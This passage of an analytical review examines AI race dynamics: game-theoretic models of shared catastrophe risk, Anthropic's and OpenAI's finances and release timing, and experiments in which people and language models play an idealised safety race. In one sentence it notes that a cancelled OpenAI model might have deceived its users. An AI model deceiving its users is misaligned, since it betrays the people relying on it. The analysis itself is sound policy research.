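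More transparency can make matters worse. With an 8% chance that the rival is rational, two rational firms can agree to stop together when news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Cooperation becomes possible again if the delay is below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

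The effect of danger also changes if the risk remains after the firms stop. A firm then stops when the proportional gain in profit from further progress falls below

λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the existing hazard rate, λ′ is the amount that further progress adds to it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose r is 10% a year and the next small step would add two percentage points to the hazard. If the existing hazard is 10% a year, the firm takes the step only if it raises profit by more than 10%. If the existing hazard is 30%, a gain of more than 5% is enough. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since a firm that already expects a catastrophe has fewer future profits to protect.

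### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan argues that even without this effect, a larger catastrophe does nothing to restrain a race. In the simplest version of the model, the first firm to deploy a system wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability p. Deployment costs I. If the system is unsafe, both firms lose D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

first firm: pV − (1 − p)D − I

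second firm: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares them. Going first is better whenever V is larger than I/p, however large D is.

For example, suppose p is 0.8, I is 10 and V is 25. If D is 100, the first firm expects to lose 10 and the second 20. If D is 1,000, they expect to lose 190 and 200. Going first is better by 10 in both cases, even though both firms expect to lose from deployment.

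Tan calls this the "suicide region", where the prize is large enough to make a firm want to go first but too small to make deployment profitable after counting the risk. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region. In the example, it covers prizes between 12.5 and 37.5 when D is 100, and between 12.5 and 262.5 when D is 1,000.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms become more careful as the danger grows. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens if a firm holds back. Tan compares going first with going second. Either way, somebody deploys a system at the same moment and with the same chance of failure, so waiting cannot make the catastrophe less likely. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep the risk at zero if both hold back.

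In the same example, the answer changes if the rival will hold back for as long as the firm does. Holding back then gives the firm a payoff of zero. With a prize of 25, it deploys only if D is less than 50, so its decision depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe.

Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. That may be right for the last days before a decisive release, when nobody has time to respond, but it is harder to accept for competition lasting several years. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, so if the firm's restraint delayed the rival's release even slightly, the second firm's p would be higher than the first's and D would no longer cancel.

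D also re-enters the calculation if a firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but this time it speeds the race up. If the firm puts its own chance of success at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.8, the advantage of going first grows by 0.05 × D, which is 5 when D is 100 and 50 when D is 1,000. This is in addition to the better chance of winning the prize. Tan calls it the "saviour premium". It is a risk of following the argument that careful developers should stay at the frontier, because the people most worried about a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

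Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning, since the winner would still take everything. Under the formula, however, such a disaster could slow the firms down if it lowered their estimate of p. If it convinced both firms that p was 0.4 instead of 0.8, the smallest prize worth racing for would double from 12.5 to 25, and the firm in the example would no longer gain by going first. The firms would slow down because they had less hope of winning the prize, and fear of the catastrophe would still play no part.

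### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is usually the wrong game for describing an AI race, although many people who think a race is unavoidable use it. In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the side that builds it loses control, the result is equally bad for both. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first.

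The table shows one side's expected payoff when W is 1 and losing control costs each side 9.

| What the sides do | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| It pauses, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither built. At 20%, each side does best to build if the other builds and to pause if the other pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. An agreement to pause is then an equilibrium, because neither side has a reason to break it if it trusts the other to keep it.

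With C for the cost of losing control, the game changes when the probability passes

W / (W + C)

which is 10% in the example. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. It is 50% only if the two are equal. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to lose the race, but the threshold doesn't depend on that.

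Tan's result also appears in this game. If the other side builds, the expected harm from losing control is the same whether one builds or pauses, so it affects the choice only if the other side pauses. Tan's model describes how to respond to a rival that will build anyway, but the case for an agreement depends on the possibility that the rival will pause.

The post's ratios suit governments better than companies. A return-maximising company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe harms. Suppose two companies are each worth 100, either could gain 300 by winning, and a company would lose all its value if it lost the race or if the winner lost control of its AI. An agreement to pause would be an equilibrium only if the risk of losing control were above 75%. Between 50% and 75%, the companies would face a prisoner's dilemma. Below 50%, neither would want an agreement,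 because each would expect to earn more if both built than if both paused. The people who run the companies might weigh the risk differently, since they could die in the catastrophe too. But one reader of the post points out that personal motives can also favour speed, since a leader might hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar condition despite its title. It models two countries that choose between ordinary development and faster development with less attention to risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. One country is certain to build AGI in this model, so cooperation means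 building it more carefully, whereas in the blog post it means not building it at all.

The disagreement about which game it is is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and how much of it the players bear. Even in a stag hunt, an agreement might not last. The post quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because one side could so easily break out. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. Fudenberg and Koh's calculations support both views to some extent. Hidden progress destroys restraint quickly when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing possible, but much more slowly when the hazard is higher.

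### How much risk comes from the contest itself?

Rivals that share a hazard can go too fast because they are competing for a prize, or because each ignores the losses its speed imposes on the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each cause adds to the risk.

Three developers pass through a "takeoff" period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of later models, but it also means more months with dangerous models. A catastrophe from any developer's system wipes out the value of all three.

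In the main calculation, three companies racing each other finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a shared rule that maximises their total value, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer another month of delay has to make the industry before a developer accepts it. The answer is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period, of at least

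Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the calculation this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, ignoring the other two developers' losses for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

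The next table shows what happens to the risk when Gan removes one or both of the causes.

| What pushes developers to go faster than the common rule | Computing spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the ignored losses | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| The ignored losses only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

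Racing is riskier than the common rule because the developers compete for a prize and because each ignores the others' losses. The share of the excess risk due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers already count each other's losses, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm from its speed gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

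If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the corresponding shares are 69%, 20% and 44%. On average, ignored losses then account for more of the excess risk than the contest does.

These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the real industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, which is why the contest accounts for so much of the 8.3%. At the resulting value, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, which doesn't look extreme. But no value of κ can produce that level of spending if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%.

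The near-halt under the common rule also depends on safety knowledge continuing to grow while capability research slows down. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and developers wouldn't slow down, whether racing or following the common rule. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A more limited rule, allowing at most 12 months of extra delay, reduces the risk from 75% to 47%.

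One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because they have slightly less to gain from speed when one competitor is barely competing. The risk falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. A milder cut to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it.

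For a developer that minimises the risk of industry catastrophe, cutting that risk from 75% to 57% is still a large improvement. But under Gan's formula, achieving it reduces the developer's chance of winning the prize, if no catastrophe happens, from one in three to about 1%.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise by all three developers to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a similar promise can hold without outside enforcement. The results differ because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can respond when another breaks the promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, and the prospect of a renewed race can deter both from breaking the promise if they would find out about a breach soon enough.

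## How large are AI developers' fixed costs, and do they hasten release?

In the models of shared risk, a firm slows down because a catastrophe would end its future profits. A firm close to bankruptcy has few future profits to protect, so its finances affect how careful it is. The two largest independent AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both promised to pay far more for computing than they currently earn. They differ in how long they could delay a release before struggling to meet those commitments.

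### What the developers owe and earn

The best figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, which Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and amended a week later. The company had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Most of these commitments are recent. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion in computing contracts that it could not cancel at the end of 2025.

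OpenAI has filed its own papers confidentially, so its figures come from investor presentations, leaks and interviews. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The figures for OpenAI's contracts and valuation come from Wall Street Journal reporting, as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026).

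| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Computing contracts | About $895 billion | About $750 billion |
| Valuation in autumn 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

An operating loss is how much a company's running costs exceed its revenue. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but that number is a poor guide to its solvency. About $94 billion of it comes from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that these notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and that accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

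Anthropic and OpenAI both spend more on developing models than on running them for customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion.

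Anthropic could survive a long delay. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its costs other than computing were running at about $21 billion a year. It could have covered a year of those costs and that year's contract payments, about $91 billion in all, without any revenue. The later payments will be harder to meet, because they average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while revenue at the latest quarter's pace is about $68 billion a year. Anthropic will have to sell much more, raise more money or cancel some of the contracts.

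OpenAI has less financial room. Its yearly revenue, projected from current sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That figure had not grown since the end of September and was nearly 20% below the company's own target, according to reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had also put the September figure close to $50 billion. If OpenAI paid the $750 billion evenly over four years, it would owe nearly $190 billion a year, while it expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. It raised $122 billion from investors in March but was struggling to complete another round in early December.

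### Which costs can change a release date?

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or test it for three more months. A return-maximiser that is sure to stay solvent considers only the costs that differ between the two choices.

| Cost | Kind | Effect on the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Training the finished model | Sunk: the developer cannot get the money back | None |
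| Computing that the developer must pay for even if it doesn't use it | Recurring and unavoidable | None while the developer can pay |
| Computing that it can cancel | Recurring, avoidable after a notice period | Small for a short delay, because the notice period may outlast it |
| Running the new model for customers | Recurring, begins with release | Makes early release slightly less profitable |
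| Extra testing | Recurring, lasts as long as the delay | Favours early release |

Anthropic cannot easily cut most of its planned spending. In an earlier draft of its S-1, about 80% of the $518 billion it planned to spend was non-cancelable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic used, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. That 80% included at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, as well as $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference.

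A contract with SpaceX is more flexible, because Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). It could cost up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. But Anthropic blamed its latest operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

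An unavoidable future bill affects a return-maximiser's choice in the same way as money it has already spent, although only the unpaid bill can still bankrupt the firm. Developers also have to commit to spending early. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it orders capacity for a future model's customers before it can know whether the model will pass its safety tests, and it must pay even if the model fails.

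Delaying a release need not leave computing capacity idle, however. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool and has told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so it could use the capacity to sell more of its existing models. Delaying a training run also frees capacity, and could even raise revenue for a few months. A pause in training is therefore easier to afford than a pause in sales, at least until the delayed model would have gone on sale.

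### Why debt matters when sunk costs do not

A debt is a fixed amount, like a sunk cost, so it would not change a return-maximiser's choice if the owners always paid it in full. But if a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose only their shares, and its lenders bear the rest of the loss. Because of this protection, called limited liability, owners can leave the worst losses out of their calculation while still counting the largest gains.

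Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, showed how debt with limited liability changes competition when firms choose their financing and then their output. In the quantity example used earlier, two return-maximisers each produced 4 and expected to earn 16 before fixed costs. Suppose firm 1 owes lenders 9 and its owners aren't liable for any shortfall, while firm 2 has no debt and bears all its losses. Firm 1's owners receive money only when demand is strong enough to repay the lenders, so they choose an output that suits a stronger than average market. They produce about 5.5, and firm 2 cuts its output to 3.3.

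Firm 1's expected earnings before repaying its debt rise to 17.9, and firm 2's fall to 10.7. The chance that firm 1 can't repay rises only from 35.4% to 36.5%. Firm 1 takes customers from its rival because its owners can ignore the worst outcomes, unlike Vetter's cautious firm, which lost customers by holding back. Brander and Lewis conclude that firms have a reason to take on some debt deliberately, to commit themselves to competing harder.

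The same reasoning applies to a release date. In another invented example, delaying a model pays 10 for certain, while releasing it early is equally likely to pay 16 or 2, an average of 9. The table shows what the owners keep after paying the lenders.

| Debt | Owners' payoff if they delay | Owners' expected payoff if they release early | Risk of insolvency if they delay | Risk of insolvency if they release early |
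|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |

For a debt D between 2 and 10, the owners get 10 − D if the firm delays and (16 − D)/2 on average if it releases early. These are equal when D is 4. If D is higher, a return-maximiser acting for its owners releases early, although the firm as a whole would be worth more if it waited. When the debt is 6, early release gains the owners 1 on average but reduces the lenders' expected repayment from 6 to 4.

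A firm that minimises its risk of insolvency waits longer. If its debt is 10 or less, it delays, because it can then still repay everything. If its debt is between 10 and 16, delay would certainly bankrupt it, so it releases early and takes the 50% chance of surviving. Above 16, it fails whatever it does. Caution about solvency therefore protects the public from an early release only while the firm can delay and still repay its debt.

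Debt can also weaken the effect of liability. Suppose the poor result comes from a catastrophe, and a court orders the developer to pay 50 in compensation, so the result falls from 2 to −48. With a debt of 6, the owners receive nothing from the poor result with or without the court order, so their expected payoff from early release is still 5, and they still prefer it to delay.

Lenders can foresee this, and if they expect an early release, they will lend no more than 4, ignoring interest, in return for a promise to repay 6. The owners then bear the cost of their incentive to release early, and would do better to sign a contract that forbids it. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* examines firms whose lenders know less than they do and offer the best loan contract available. In that case, the cost of finance outweighs the effect of limited liability, and debt makes firms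 compete less aggressively.

The effect of debt on output also depends on the costs of bankruptcy itself. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly*, found that if these costs are fixed, a firm with more debt has a reason to produce more. If they are proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. Evidence from other industries is also mixed, partly because rivals can compete harder against a firm whose debt makes it look vulnerable.

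AI developers don't seem to owe enough for debt to change their choices. Anthropic's only debt in the ordinary sense is $6.2 billion in convertible notes held by Amazon, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats as practically converted into shares. Its unavoidable computing contracts resemble debt, because Anthropic must pay its suppliers before its owners receive anything. But those owners hold shares worth more than a trillion dollars, so they still have a lot to lose from a disastrous release.

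That could change quickly, because the contracts would stay the same size if the company's value fell. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value dropped from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A much larger fall could put its owners in the same position as the owners in the example with a debt of 6 or 12.

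### Has financial need changed actual release dates?

In several documented cases, developers have delayed releases despite financial pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were hurrying to release their own models. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Bloomberg's account as retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. The funding round did not prevent a short delay, but we can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if the tests had needed six months.

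OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was losing more money. It cancelled the launch in October 2026, the same month it emerged that its projected yearly revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion it had told investors. A company that released whatever it could to impress investors would probably not have cancelled a flagship model then. But a return-maximiser could have made the same choice, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and a model that deceived its users might have lost it customers.

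In its latest delay, Anthropic put off the main training run for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed this in its S-1 and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue. On 30 November, after its shares had begun trading, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks, until January 2027. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

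Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much this delay cost. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It released the products that earned money that quarter while delaying a training run that would have earned nothing for months. The blog accepts that a company would risk legal trouble by inventing a delay in a prospectus, so there probably was some delay.

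The timing of the November releases is weak evidence that the flotation hastened them, because Anthropic released models often throughout 2026 and any given date was likely to fall near a launch. Stronger evidence that money had moved a release forward would be an earlier plan with a later date, or an account from someone who took part in the decision. None of the cases above includes either. Their absence is only weak evidence that money doesn't hasten releases, because a company gains from publicising a delay for safety and has good reason to keep quiet about rushing a release for money.

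Financial need has changed other decisions at OpenAI. Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT "disturbing" and a last resort, but OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). By the end of November, ads were bringing in about $3 billion a year. OpenAI also shut down its Sora video model as costs rose. These decisions were about what to sell, so they are not direct evidence about release dates, but they show that OpenAI gives up earlier preferences when it needs revenue.

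The argument that financial pressure hastens releases therefore rests mostly on inference from how developers earn their income. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, its share of business spending on the two companies reached nearly 60%, up from about 20% in January, then fell to the mid-30s. A developer that releases nothing for half a year could lose much of its income, and one with large contracts to pay would find that loss harder to absorb.

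These swings also suggest that the advantage of releasing first may not last. If customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, the later market share of the firm that released first (k in the timing model) is closer to one half. A return-maximiser then has less reason to release before it has finished testing. It still loses sales while it waits, but it can win customers back later. A developer short of cash benefits less, because it may not be able to wait for them to return.

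### What makes waiting affordable

If a developer has other products on sale, delaying a release by a few weeks costs little compared with its reserves. Anthropic's revenue is about $7.8 billion every six weeks at its latest quarterly pace. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion, or 0.6% of the company's cash and short-term investments. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives about $0.6 billion, roughly one-twentieth of its latest quarterly operating loss. Neither loss would threaten the company's survival. A delay becomes dangerous when it lasts long enough for customers to leave the existing models, or when it frightens the investors who fund the company's losses.

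Revenue from existing models can fund a long delay while they still sell. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of running its models for customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. But prices are falling. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and freely downloadable models follow a few months behind at lower prices. A developer that plans to rely on revenue from an old model has to expect its income to shrink during the delay.

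AI developers with rich parent companies can wait longer to release a system. Google can support its AI work with income from advertising and cloud computing, while Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI. Google's cautious first release of Gemini 4 Argon to a small group fits this pattern, though its finances may have had nothing to do with that decision. Google's resources also have limits, and in late 2026 it was seeking outside money for data centres. Its wealth may also put pressure on its rivals to release sooner, because Google could outlast them in a price war.

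Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and also own shares in it. They would lose from its collapse, so they have a reason to let it pay later if it struggles. But they also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, CNA reports.

Patient shareholders also give a developer time. Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot force them to hurry or to wait. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that Amodei's training delay became news, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

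Fear of losing customers can give a developer reason to delay a release even when its owners care only about money. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can reduce their spending at any time. If a badly tested model damaged one of these businesses, Anthropic could lose more than it would earn by selling the model a few weeks sooner. This incentive helps prevent failures that customers would notice and blame on the developer, but it does much less to prevent harm to people who buy nothing from the company.

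## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

The record of AI releases is short and mostly private, so outsiders can't tell what a developer would have done with more money or without a rival. Experimenters, by contrast, can change one condition at a time, and older industries have decades of accident records. But this evidence mostly measures how people and firms respond to competition or financial pressure. None of the studies below compares a return-maximiser with a firm that truly minimises its probability of failure, so none tests Vetter's result directly.

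### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

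Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Against a safe rival it paid 2.4, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it paid 2, compared with 0.6. Most of the money was in the final prize of 100, worth £2, which went to the player who had gone furthest or was split between players who tied.

A winner could suffer a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum risk of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Each tied player faced a risk based on their own choices in the same way, but losers faced none and kept their payments from each round.

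The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected earnings if both players made the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe | Participants' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
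| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate when each pattern is stable for players who never vary their choice. If p is the maximum risk, a player facing a safe rival does better to be safe when

59 > 121.6 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 0.515. A player facing an unsafe rival does better to be unsafe when

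68 × (1 − p) > 5.4

which holds when p is below about 0.921. Only unsafe play is stable below 0.515, therefore, and only safe play is stable above 0.921. In between, each player does best to match the other, as in the timing model when k is 0.7.

Both patterns are stable at 60% and 90% risk, but the case for safety is much stronger at 90%. At 60% risk, a player who had to choose once for the whole race should choose safe development only if the chance of facing a safe rival was above about 68%. At 90% risk, a 3% chance would be enough. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at the higher risk, but they found no difference.

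The 10% group did choose unsafe development more often. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically clear in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict their choices.

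The finding in the study's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, so players who were behind were the most likely to take the risk and players who were ahead were the least likely. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. After a round in which a player had chosen unsafe development, the estimated relationship is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again. Habit could explain that, since people who often choose unsafe development tend to get ahead.

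A player who is behind may also take risks without fear of losing. Unsafe development earns a player 1.4 more in each round whatever the rival does, and only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose can therefore take the extra money without expecting a setback, much as the owners of an indebted company can gamble with their lenders' money.

The two thresholds also stop applying once players can change their choices between rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can choose unsafe development once, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for always staying safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han let players copy each other's last move, always choosing safety is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk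 levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. A rival that took only slightly more risk could similarly exploit a developer known to put safety first unconditionally.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rates for the models were 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models.

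A model can have a similar average to people and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, hardly helped to predict the model's. People also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

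Some models responded to the maximum risk more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe choices fell from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. But a model playing against a copy of itself faces a rival that reasons the same way, which makes it easier for both to settle on safety, so the results don't show how Claude Opus 5 would respond to an aggressive rival.

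It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but the study doesn't report this test for them.

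In the experiment most relevant to safety-first developers, Pham and colleagues told models how willing they should be to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious to the least cautious instruction raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 84% of the time with no such instruction and about 3% of the time with one of the two most cautious instructions. A player's aim can therefore strongly affect its choices even under competition, at least when the player is a program that follows instructions and has no investors to satisfy.

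### Airline profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money can save on maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She compared the yearly accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Her model accounted for flight length, experience, international flights, Alaska's harsh conditions and industry-wide changes in safety.

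Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had accident rates 7.4% lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect is larger and clearer when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it unlikely that the link exists only because good managers improve both profit and safety.

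The effect seems to depend on an airline's size. When airlines are compared with their own records, the same rise in margin goes with roughly 20% fewer accidents at the smallest airlines in the sample and has no clear effect at the largest. Rose found a sharper contrast in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, whereas among large airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so the accident figures are more reliable.

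Rose's study supports a link between safety and profits better than one between safety and the risk of insolvency. Low profits don't always put a firm close to insolvency, and her results on insolvency risk are mixed. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital, the money available for short-term needs, reported fewer incidents, but small and large airlines with more of it reported more incidents.

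More competition did not make flying more dangerous overall either. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. Competition could still have made individual airlines less safe by cutting their profits, while better technology or other changes offset the effect.

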